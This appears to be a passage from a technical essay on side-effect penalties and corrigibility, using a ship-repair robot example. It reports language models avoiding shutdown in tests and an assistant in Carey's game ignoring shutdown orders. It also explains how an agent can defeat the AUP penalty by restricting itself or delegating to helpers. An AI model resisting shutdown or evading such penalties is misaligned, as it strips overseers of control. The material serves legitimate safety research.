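where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state at step $i$ under the default policy. The agent therefore gets the average reward, minus a weighted loss of attainable utility relative to doing nothing. The weight $p/(1-p)$ stands where λ stands in AUP. It is about 0.11 for $p$ = 0.1, when the average wait is ten steps, and 1 for $p$ = 0.5, when it is two. The sooner the designers expect to answer, the less the agent can earn in the meantime, so the more its later ability should count. In the original account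 of AUP, λ loosely expressed how wrong the primary reward might be. In the game, $D$ expresses that doubt and the weight depends only on timing.

These weights don't carry over directly to AUP, though. The agent in the game is penalized for a lasting loss at every step until the announcement, while AUP compares each action with idling from the present state, so it penalizes the loss only once. At γ = 0.996, the game's total penalty for a permanent loss of 1 is 0.96 when $p$ = 0.1 and 0.99 when $p$ = 0.5. Setting λ to 0.11 in an AUP agent without a scale term would therefore make the penalty too small by a factor of almost nine.

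The choice of default policy also matters much less here than in AUP. The default's value is a constant that the agent can't influence, so every default leads to the same best policy. In the gridworlds, by contrast, changing AUP's baseline changed which tasks it failed. On AXRP, Turner mentioned a harder case, a world shaped like a branching tree, in which the agent always moves forward and every move closes off some branches. AUP has no natural no-op there, but the formula for $R'$ doesn't require one.

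### The ship with an answer on the way

Suppose the ship robot makes its one choice now and then idles until the museum says what it meant. Suppose also that this happens soon enough that discounting doesn't matter. The robot's expected total is then the reward for the repair plus the average attainable utility it has left. This calculation treats the repair reward as the average reward before the announcement and assumes it has the same units as the attainable utilities.

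| Option | Repair reward | Average attainable utility, M and F | Total | Average attainable utility, M, F and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace and burn | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| Replace and store | 0.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 6.33 | 7.13 |

If the robot gives M and F equal credence, it stores the old planks. As before, dividing F's credence among extra copies of F changes nothing. Storing the planks beats burning them whenever the credence in M is above about 0.02.

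The last two columns add C, the archaeologist's reading, and give each of the three readings a credence of one third. Both repairs ruin the site, so the robot waits. AUP at λ = 1 stored the planks and ruined the site even with C on the list. The results differ because the game in effect uses a larger λ. When every reading has an attainable utility of 10 after waiting, the game makes the same choices between these options as AUP would with λ = 10. Designers who accept the game's assumptions no longer have to guess λ. But the robot becomes very cautious. If M and F share the remaining credence equally, it won't repair the ship once C has a credence above about 0.03. This caution makes sense because an answer is coming and the robot can do the repair afterwards. If the museum had fixed a date for its answer more than about 380 steps away, then at γ = 0.996 the robot would store the planks even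 with C at one third.

The designers still need common units. If they scored M out of 0.1 instead of 10, losing the timbers would lower the score by only 0.05 on average, and the robot would burn them. But they can rescale F without affecting the choice between these three options, because none of them changes F and the game has no scale term through which an unaffected reading could reduce the weight of the others.

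The game also handles opposed readings better than AUP, which in the slipway example always favours letting the ship slide into the sea. If neither action earns any other reward, the robot in the game secures the ship on land when keeping it dry is the more likely reading.

### Gains in ability

Suppose the robot could treat the old timbers with a preservative that raises M's attainable utility from 10 to 14 and leaves F at 10. In the game, this adds 2 to the robot's expected total. AUP with λ = 10 subtracts 2, because it penalizes changes in either direction. The example seems to clearly favor the game's rule, since the preservative helps under one reading and does no harm under the other.

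But the same rule would reward the robot for taking control of the museum's budget, which would help it serve both M and F. The game would also give the robot no reason to protect the museum's ability to correct it, because the announcement arrives at a random time whatever the robot has done. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent that maximises its POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or might wander too far away for them to reach. AUP's penalty for gains protects against these dangers, which the rules of the game leave out.

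The game doesn't justify AUP in its current form. Turner and colleagues say they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to the game. They describe choosing a baseline, and deciding whether to count only losses or changes in both directions, as "more of an art than a science".

### How AUP scores when the goal is revealed

Turner and colleagues had no derivation, so they tested how well AUP plays the game. They reused the Options gridworld, which contains a crate, and the Damage gridworld, which contains a pacing person. They compared an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.01 against a plain agent that maximised the primary reward. Each agent followed its policy for ten steps. They then revealed a held-out goal, which neither agent had known in advance, and added the most the agent could earn for that goal from where it stood.

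There were 1,000 random goals, the intended goal and its opposite. The intended goal gave a reward of 1 for being at the target and subtracted 2 for the side effect, and the opposite goal reversed both signs.

| Held-out goal | AUP's gain over the plain agent, Options | AUP's gain over the plain agent, Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals, share with a gain | 78% | 49% |
| Random goals, mean gain | 15.59 | 1.22 |
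| Random goals, median gain | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended goal | 472 | 495 |
| Opposite of the intended goal | −2 | −20 |

A random goal can be worth at most 250 at γ = 0.996, so the mean gain is about 6 per cent of the maximum in Options and about 0.5 per cent in Damage. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results for Damage differ so much. One explanation that fits the numbers is that an agent that has spared the person can still bump into them later. The AUP agent then loses only a few steps when a random goal is easier to serve with the person gone, but can gain a lot when the goal is easier to serve with the person there. That would produce a median near zero and a few large gains.

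Of the goals in these experiments, the opposite goal comes closest to a rival reading, because it disagrees with the intended goal about whether the side effect is good. With equal credence in the two goals, AUP's average gain is 235 in Options and about 238 in Damage. The average gain stays positive as long as credence in the intended goal is above 0.4 per cent in Options and 4 per cent in Damage.

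However, these two readings are easy to hedge between. The side effect is irreversible, but the agent can cause it at any time, so by waiting it can still serve either goal. In Damage, the loss of 20 is about equal to the reward lost over ten steps without a side effect worth 2 per step. Waiting isn't possible in the slipway case. The plain agent is also a weak comparison, since it has usually caused the side effect before the announcement. The experiment didn't include an agent that maximised $R'$, so it doesn't show how far AUP falls short of the best possible play.

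It can't settle the disagreement about gains either. Turner and colleagues also ran a version of AUP without the absolute value, which penalizes the agent for gains in ability and rewards it for losses. This is the reverse of what the game rewards, yet the agent learned exactly the same policies as with ordinary AUP, and so got the same scores.

### Future tasks and a filter against interference

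Two years before the delayed specification game, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had proposed a similar idea. Their agent expects that its current task will end at some point and that someone will then give it another task in the same environment. At each step before the end, it receives an extra reward of

$$\beta\,(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s),$$

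where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$ and β sets how much future tasks count. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. Turner and colleagues regard this as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, with $D$ spread evenly over goals of the form "be in this state". The weight β doesn't come from the timing of an announcement, though. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest value that still let the agent do its current task.

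An agent rewarded for future ability has a reason to stop anything that would reduce that ability, including things that people are doing on purpose. In one gridworld, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. An eaten dish is no use for any future task, so the agent takes it off the belt. Choosing a different $F$ does not easily remove this incentive. In a world with two states, where idling leads irreversibly from the first to the second, Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent prefers to stay in the first unless tasks in the second are at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely as tasks in the first, which is 100 times at $\gamma = 0.99$.

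Their remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. In a world without randomness, the agent's credit for each future task is the lower of the two agents' values:

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the state the imaginary agent would be in. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, its value for tasks that need the sushi is zero, so saving the dish earns no credit. The filter thus treats gains differently from both AUP and the delayed game, because it neither charges for them nor rewards them. Krakovna and colleagues prove that with this filter, and without a current task to do, the agent can't do better than the baseline policy, so it has no reason to interfere.

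In tests, an agent that calculated the future-task reward exactly left the sushi alone only when the filter was applied. It also avoided the side effects in every task small enough for an exact calculation. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. This agent still caused some side effects, about one per episode in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent without any extra reward.

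In the ship example, the filter matters if someone else is about to act. Suppose a crew is coming to take the old timbers away. The delayed game without the filter gives the robot a reason to stop the crew, because the robot assigns M a credence of 0.5 and M is unattainable without the timbers. With the filter, the robot lets the crew take them. That is right if the museum sent the crew because it had settled on F, but a serious mistake if the crew has come to the wrong ship.

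The proof doesn't extend to worlds with randomness. If a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should not interfere when the visitor is going to knock it over, and should avoid breaking the vase when the visitor isn't. To do this, the agent would have to know in advance what the visitor will do, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to give it that knowledge outside a simulation. They also suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback instead of treating all states alike. A list of readings with credences would be a small, hand-made distribution of that kind.

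### An answer that is late or partial

Theorem 2.7 shows that as the expected wait for the announcement grows without limit, the agent's best policy is to maximise the average reward $\bar R$. So if the museum never answers, saving the timbers for later has no value.

People are also unlikely to state a complete reward function all at once. The museum might say only that it cares more about the wood than about the rigging, or might frown when the robot picks up a saw. Other assistance games are designed to use such hints. *AssistanceZero* trained an assistant in the building game Minecraft, where the user could have had any of more than $10^{400}$ goals, according to *The Oversight Game*. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only what the human does, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms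 for Assistance Games*. Armstrong's advice to ask first doesn't apply to the delayed game, because the rules fix when the goal is revealed.

### A true goal that the prior leaves out

In Turner and colleagues' definition, $D$ can cover every possible reward function over states. A list of two or three readings covers far fewer, and the true goal may not be on it. If the robot gives credence only to M and F and the museum then announces C, the robot must obey under the rules of the game, but it has already ruined the site.

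An agent that treats instructions as evidence may still disobey them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an assistant chooses between a risky path, worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the user, and a safe one, worth 1. Only the user knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the assistant calculates the value of the risky path as $2 + 52\theta$. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the assistant takes the risky path whatever the user says about θ, and it also ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5 per cent of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1, the user loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 the user gains in the best case.

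Carey shows that hard-coding the assistant to obey a shutdown instruction makes the game worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9, but only if the assistant can't avoid the states where the button works. An agent's credences over readings therefore shouldn't be its only reason to accept a correction, because those credences may be what needs correcting.

Designers could reserve some credence for readings nobody has thought of. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models a related problem, in which an agent considers refining its values without knowing what distinctions it will discover. The agent has a probability distribution over how refinement might change its valuations, and the paper notes that a catch-all category can represent options the agent hasn't yet contemplated. A catch-all reading is harder to use in the delayed game, because nobody can calculate the attainable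 utility of an unknown goal. Random goals could stand in for it, but they give little protection to a narrow reading such as C.

Spreading credence evenly over every reward function that fits the training data would be no better. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a formal argument about shutdown that makes this assumption. It implies that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is at least as likely as not to steal an albino one, because its training never included albino snakes. Thorstad objects that current systems generalise much better than this. An agent that hedged with this prior would give the intended reading no more credence than any accidental one, so it would in effect be protecting a set of random goals.

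### Whether the agent accepts the new goal

The agent in the game switches goals willingly because the true reward function was its goal all along. An agent that maximises only the provisional goal has a reason to resist the switch, since almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. The ship robot might therefore try to avoid hearing that the museum meant the timbers.

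The evidence that AI systems resist in this way is mixed. Thorstad reviews a test in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 per cent for one of them and 2 per cent for another, but only to 72 per cent for the third. In a follow-up by other researchers, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that there is little evidence of resistance when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

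Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the incentive to resist instead of relying on clear requests. In Hudson's example, an agent on its way to a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Forbidding the agent to refuse gives it a reason to press the button, while rewarding it for accepting gives it a reason to trigger requests on purpose.

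Hudson's transformation first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, which makes the detour to the button pointless. It then replaces the agent's goal $G$ with a new reward for each action $a$:

$$R_C(s,a) = Q_G(s, a \text{ while refusing updates}) + \delta \cdot [\text{the agent accepts updates}].$$

The first part of the reward is the value the action would have under $G$ if the agent refused updates, and the agent receives it whether or not it refuses. The second part is a small bonus δ for accepting. The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent considers only this immediate reward and not what will happen to its goal later. It therefore heads straight for the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes.

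Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value its own survival, and that the agent loses no performance before an update arrives. In a gridworld test of the example, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents with the original goal or one of several simpler fixes almost never did. Describing the transformed goal in a prompt greatly reduced language models' attempts to disable a monitor that could shut them down.

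The transformation would solve the ship robot's reluctance to switch, but it would also remove its reason to hedge. In the delayed game, the robot saves the timbers because it expects an announcement. Hudson's agent values every action as though it would refuse all updates, which corresponds to $p$ = 0 in Theorem 2.9. With the repair as its original goal, it would burn the timbers and then readily accept the goal of preserving them. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage can happen before anyone requests an update, and suggests combining the method with work on conservative behaviour such as AUP. One could make $R_{\text{AUP}}$ the original goal and then transform it, so that the agent still has the timbers when the museum answers and accepts that answer.

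Such an agent would still protect only its own ability to serve each reading. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both AUP and the future-task method. If the robot locks the timbers in a shed that only it can open, its attainable utility for M stays high, but the museum's conservators can no longer reach the wood.

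## Protecting what other agents can achieve

Suppose the ship robot has locked the old planks in the shed. It can keep the only key and get a reward of 0.8 for the repair, or leave the key in the museum's office and get 0.75. Either way, it can do equally well by M, the reading on which the ship is its original timbers. Both choices have the same AUP penalty of 0.05 at λ = 1, so the robot keeps the key, which scores 0.75 after the penalty, compared with 0.70 for returning it. The museum's conservators then cannot get in to treat the wood.

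Changing M to reward only states in which the conservators can reach the timbers wouldn't help. The robot could still bring about such a state at any time by unlocking the door, so its attainable utility would hardly change. The locked door is harmless in the delayed specification game, because the robot opens the shed once the museum announces that it meant the timbers. It matters if the robot has broken down by then or moved to another job, or if the museum prefers to do the work itself.

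### A reward for other people's prospects

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding an agent for what other people can achieve after it has acted. In the basic setting, the agent acts until it reaches a terminal state. The others act only after that, each following a fixed policy. A household robot that works while the residents are out roughly fits this setting.

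The acting agent starts with a finite set $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. A value function gives the total reward that someone can expect to collect from each state onwards. The functions may belong to different people, or they may be several guesses about one person. If $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in $s'$, its new reward is

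$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal,} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.} \end{cases}$$

The simplest choice for $F$ is the expected value, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$. A more cautious choice is the worst case, the lowest $V(s')$ among the functions with positive probability. A third is $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This choice penalizes the agent for leaving people worse off than at the start but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off.

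Designers set the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, called caring coefficients, by hand. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ the agent ignores everyone else. With both at 1 and no discounting, it values a unit of someone else's expected reward as much as a unit of its own. Designers can also count only the person who would end up worst off, or give each person $i$ a separate coefficient, which changes the bonus to $\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds two more options: larger coefficients for people with lower expected returns, and a vote to combine the value functions within a group. Designers still have to decide what the weights should be, and the problem of units arises again because different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

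Giving the agent the bonus only at the end can also give it a reason never to finish. If it expects to leave people with a negative value, it can put off the loss by carrying on. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish under the expected-value version if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to reach an end. That result wouldn't cover a robot that gets a positive reward for each plank it replaces.

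### Kitchens, dolls and gardens

The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent with the expected-value bonus in a small simulated kitchen that cooks use one after another. It compared this agent with one that had no bonus and one modelled on the future-task method, which valued the final state by how well the agent itself could do the next cook's task. Each entry below gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next cook.

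| Agent | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Bonus for its own future ability | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Bonus for the next cook's ability | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the two cooks have the same abilities, and both bonuses get the agent to close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy that the acting agent doesn't. One step of cleaning would be enough for the agent, but the next cook needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. In Salt, the acting agent is tall and may leave the salt on a high shelf, where the next cook takes longer to get it. In Cookies, both bonuses get the agent to help without being asked, by turning on an oven that it doesn't need itself.

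These agents knew the next cook's value function exactly, so the results show how useful correct information about someone's abilities can be, but not what happens when that information is wrong. Alamdari and colleagues also didn't run AUP in the kitchen.

In a second test, the three versions of $F$ led to different behaviour. Six agents, each with its own door, want to play with the same doll, and the first agent has to decide where to leave it. If $F$ is the expected value, the agent leaves the doll near the majority. If $F$ is the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under the third version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one agent. An agent that considers only its own future ability leaves the doll by its own door.

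The weights determine how much of its own score an agent will give up to help others. In the 2021 paper, two agents share a building site with only one key to the factory, and each needs the key to make a box. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123, which includes a penalty of 100 for never finishing. Returning the key takes one extra step, which lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it as soon as $\alpha_2$, the weight on the second agent, is above 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own score by 8 and raises the second's by 8.

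Large weights can lead an agent to take drastic steps to help others. In another test, an agent can take a short cut through a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the long way. This is consistent with the weights, since one more person trampling the flowers counts as 200 at a weight of 10 but only 20 at a weight of 1.

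### How this differs from AUP

AUP protects the acting agent's own abilities, while this method protects those of whoever holds the value functions. AUP also penalizes gains, but none of this method's three versions does. The expected-value and worst-case versions reward the agent for improving people's prospects, and the third ignores improvements. This removes AUP's penalty on helpful changes, but also its protection against an agent that makes itself harder to switch off. A considerate agent leaves its off-switch alone only if disabling it would lower someone's value function.

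A penalty on the agent's own abilities can also conflict with a reward for other people's. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines the two in gridworlds where a person may be trapped in a large vat, which the agent can smash. When the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, an ordinary learner smashed it to get through, freeing the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes. Adding only the side-effect penalty cut this to 0.3 per cent, and adding an empathy reward as well raised it to 99.8 per cent. With both terms, the agent also left 99.2 per cent of vats intact in a level with nobody to rescue. But the empathy reward uses the agent's own value estimates, calculated as if it stood where the person is. This works here because a vat would trap the agent too, but it would presumably fail in the peanut kitchen.

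The remaining difference is that AUP assumes optimal behaviour, whereas Alamdari and colleagues allow value functions based on how a person will actually behave. Suppose the conservators only look for keys on a hook by the office door, and the robot leaves the key on a ledge behind the shed. An optimal searcher would find it within the hour, so an optimal value function falls only slightly. A value function based on the conservators' habits falls to zero. This second function may exaggerate the loss, because a fixed policy leaves out the possibility that they would notice the empty hook and ask around.

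The conservators' knowledge matters here as much as what they can lift or reach. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing method to avoid some harmful effects on what others know and believe, though only in certain cases.

### Readings held by people

Designers can use this method as a hedge by turning each reading into a value function for the people who would act on it. In the ship example, these functions measure what the museum's staff could achieve under M and under F, the reading on which the ship is a working vessel. Suppose the staff are good at conserving timber but have no shipwright. If the robot does nothing, they can achieve 10 under M but only 4 under F. Each reading has a probability of 0.5, both weights are 1, and there is no discounting.

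| Option | Robot's reward | AUP score, λ = 1 | Staff's value, M | Staff's value, F | Considerate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Replace and burn | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Replace, store, keep the key | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Replace, store, return the key | 0.75 | 0.70 | 9 | 10 | 10.25 |

The considerate robot returns the key. It also rates keeping the key slightly below burning the planks, because wood behind a door that the staff can't open is worth as little to them as ash. This ranking is too harsh on keeping the key if someone might later force the lock, and a designer could reasonably want AUP's penalty as well, to keep the wood in existence. Under the third version of $F$, the staff's gain under $F$ no longer counts, and returning the key scores only slightly higher than waiting, 7.25 against 7.

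Rewarding gains becomes dangerous when the list of readings is wrong. Suppose that after the repair the robot could fit modern steel fastenings, at a loss of 1 to itself, and raise the staff's value under F from 10 to 13. The expected bonus of 1.5 exceeds that loss, so the robot does the work without being asked. If the museum wanted a ship that its original builders would recognise, and nobody listed that reading, the robot has done damage that its task didn't require. An AUP robot would have no reason to fit the fastenings, and neither would a considerate one that used the third version. A larger $\alpha_2$ makes the problem worse. At 10, the robot would give up as much as 15 to do the same job. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) warns that an agent with an inappropriate distribution might cause more side effects "in a misguided effort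 to help others".

Considering other agents also creates many more chances for error. AUP needs only two Q-functions, one for M and one for F. If a conservator, a sailor and an archaeologist might each act on either reading, the considerate robot needs six value functions, and each depends on that person's abilities, knowledge and habits. Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning such functions by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they haven't attempted it for realistic cases. Observation alone can be ambiguous. A conservator who never visits the timbers may not value them, in which case the robot can throw them away, or may not have a key, in which case the robot should hand it over.

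### Bystanders, and people with unknown goals

A list of possible readings of a goal usually covers what the person who gave the order might want, and an agent that serves this person well may still harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this harm in 400 randomly generated gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes for the user. It measured how much the bystander's own actions affected the state of the grid three steps later. This measure detects a loss that a test of reachable states can miss. For example, the conservators might still be able to get the timbers, but only if the robot chooses to fetch them.

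Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts. Both extremes occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped with it reduced the bystander's influence in 96 per cent of layouts, while one that maximised the user's influence did so in 27 per cent. So an assistant that focuses on one person's goal can do more harm to bystanders than one that keeps that person's options open.

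Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user's reward fell significantly. They weighted both people equally and note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* uses an order of priority instead of weights. The agent first rules out actions unacceptable for the person in its care, then pursues its own objective using the actions that remain.

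Designers can avoid guessing people's goals if they protect the ability to reach many possible ones. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define $C_h^g(s)$ as the discounted probability that person $h$ reaches goal $g$ from state $s$, given how the robot expects everyone to behave. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

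where they suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours goals that the person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose with certainty among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits.

If the staff had only two possible goals, conserving the timbers and sailing the ship, losing the key would lower the measure from 1 bit to 0. If they also had 1,000 other goals that didn't involve the timbers, losing it would lower the measure by about 0.001 bits. A narrow reading such as M therefore gets little protection from a broad set of human goals, just as it did from a broad set of the agent's own. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the robot forms beliefs about people's actual goals and includes them in the measure. Designers could use this approach to give M more weight.

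Their analysis is theoretical so far, and some of the behaviour it predicts would suit the museum. In one small model, a person gives wrong orders 10 per cent of the time, and the robot's best policy is to ask for one confirmation before obeying. Other predictions are less welcome. The robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because that would permanently end its help. It might also encourage false beliefs about how other people will behave, if those beliefs made everyone's goals easier to reach.

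In the 2025 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham have the robot assume that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. In the locked shed example, conservators who think the robot might refuse to open the door won't plan to work on the timbers. The robot can therefore increase their power by giving them the key, or by binding itself to unlock the door whenever they ask.

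## When the agent can restrict its own future actions

A robot that binds itself to unlock the shed on request gives up some of its later choices, and the museum would welcome that. But an agent that can limit its own later choices can also defeat the AUP penalty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out, and Turner reported in 2020, that an agent that can add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions can redefine the optimal values on which the penalty depends.

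### What the formula measures

If $\Pi$ is the set of policies open to this particular agent, its attainable utility for each auxiliary goal is

$$V_i^*(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

Removing policies from $\Pi$ can lower this maximum but cannot raise it. An agent can therefore make the world more useful for a goal, prevent itself from using the improvement, and leave its measured attainable utility unchanged. Suppose one action would double what anyone could do in the museum's yard, so that the robot's attainable utility rises from 10 to 20 for both M (the ship is its timbers) and F (the ship is a working vessel). The penalty and the scale term are both 20, so the deduction from the robot's reward is λ. If the robot also limits itself so that the most it can get under either reading is still 10, the deduction is zero. Other agents in the yard can still use the extra capacity.

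The no-op causes the other half of the problem, because its penalty is zero whatever the agent did earlier. Once the agent has started something else that will do the work, it can idle without further penalty. If the primary reward depends on the state of the world, the agent collects that reward no matter what brought the state about.

The penalty can then have little effect, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to reach this position, each with a scaled penalty of 0.5, and then gets a reward of 1 per step while it idles. At γ = 0.996, the penalties add up to about 4.9λ and the rewards to about 240, so only a λ above about 49 would deter it. The ship robot stops storing the planks at λ = 16. No single weight would prevent the ten-step plan and still allow the repair. Longer rollouts may raise the penalty for the ten steps, but they also measure only what this agent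 could do.

The problem may come partly from the mathematical setting. In a Markov decision process, the designers fix the set of actions in advance, and the model doesn't separately represent an agent changing how it chooses among them. A reader suggested to Turner that this was the root of the problem, and Turner thought it plausible.

### Why more readings don't help

A longer list of readings makes an exact offset harder to find. With fifty readings, the robot has to leave fifty attainable utilities about where idling would leave them, and a restriction that works for M and F may not work for C, the archaeologist's reading. But every reading enters the formula in the same way, as a maximum over this robot's own options. The no-op has no penalty under any of them, so its total penalty is zero however many readings are on the list.

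It matters more whether the penalty counts losses or gains. Lindner and colleagues write penalties of this family as

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, and $w_x$ is the weight of goal $x$. AUP gives every goal the same weight and uses the absolute value for $f$. That amounts to one penalty on losses, $\max(0, x)$, plus another on gains, $\max(0, -x)$. Armstrong worked out which of the two still constrains an agent that has left work to something else.

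The agent and its helper together can always do at least as well as the agent could given how the helper would actually respond. So if the agent's own attainable utility for M hasn't fallen, the pair's hasn't fallen either, and the limit on losses covers both. The limit on gains doesn't extend to the pair, because the two together may be able to do far more than the agent could alone.

A hedge mainly needs protection against losses, but Armstrong's result preserves that protection only if the baseline is a world in which the agent has never acted. Under AUP's own baseline, idling from the present state, neither half of the penalty remains effective. Once a process that will slowly ruin the timbers is under way, M's attainable utility can fall from 10 to 0 over a series of idle steps, with no penalty at any step. Designers could go back to the never-acted baseline, but in the gridworlds that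 baseline made AUP put the vase back on the conveyor belt.

The obvious remedy is to measure what the agent and everything it has set in motion could do together, but Armstrong objects that nobody knows how to specify what counts as the agent's creation. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which deals with groups of AI agents, proposes measuring which interventions remain available to the supervisor as the group learns and delegates. It leaves the theory to future work, calling for conditions under which changes to the group preserve those interventions, and for results on when nobody can separate the forbidden effects from the service people need. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a guarantee for agents that create successors, under assumptions about how accurately they learn.

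### A rise in ability that the auxiliary goals miss

Turner describes a related gap that doesn't require an agent to restrict itself. Agents mostly gain power to serve their own goals, and the ability to achieve auxiliary goals is only a proxy for that power. An agent that searches hard for plans with a high primary reward and a low penalty will tend to find plans where the proxy fails. Its ability to achieve its primary goal can then rise steeply while its ability to achieve each auxiliary goal stays the same.

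A short list of readings seems especially vulnerable to this problem. The ship robot is rewarded for replacing rotten planks. Suppose nobody specified whose planks, and the robot could take control of every vessel in the harbour in one step and then earn 1 per step indefinitely. Its attainable utility for the primary reward would rise from about 1 to 249. M and F concern only the museum's ship, so their attainable utilities would stay at 10, and taking the fleet would have no penalty at any λ. If the penalty used random goals defined over the whole harbour, it would probably reflect some of the change.

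### Turner's revised penalty

In 2020 Turner proposed closing this gap by removing the stand-ins. The proposal rests on a conjecture that agents with bad goals cause catastrophes because they seek power, and that they seek power to gain more reward. If so, designers should limit the agent's ability to earn its own primary reward.

Turner first makes the primary reward $R$ the only auxiliary goal, so that the penalty becomes

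$$\lambda\,\frac{\big|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\big|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The penalty now measures the agent's ability to achieve $R$, so it includes any rise in that ability. Strictly, the agent maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$ rather than $R$, but $R_{\text{AUP}}$ is $R$ minus a penalty, so the most $R_{\text{AUP}}$ the agent can get is never more than the most $R$ it could get.

This version has an obvious defect. $Q_R(s,a)$ includes the reward for the action itself, so the agent is paying for doing its job as well as for becoming more powerful. Turner therefore drops the immediate reward and compares only the prospects afterwards:

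$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_R^*(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,\varnothing)}\big[V_R^*(s'')\big].$$

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to collect as much reward as it can in a single step, since doing so is no longer penalized.

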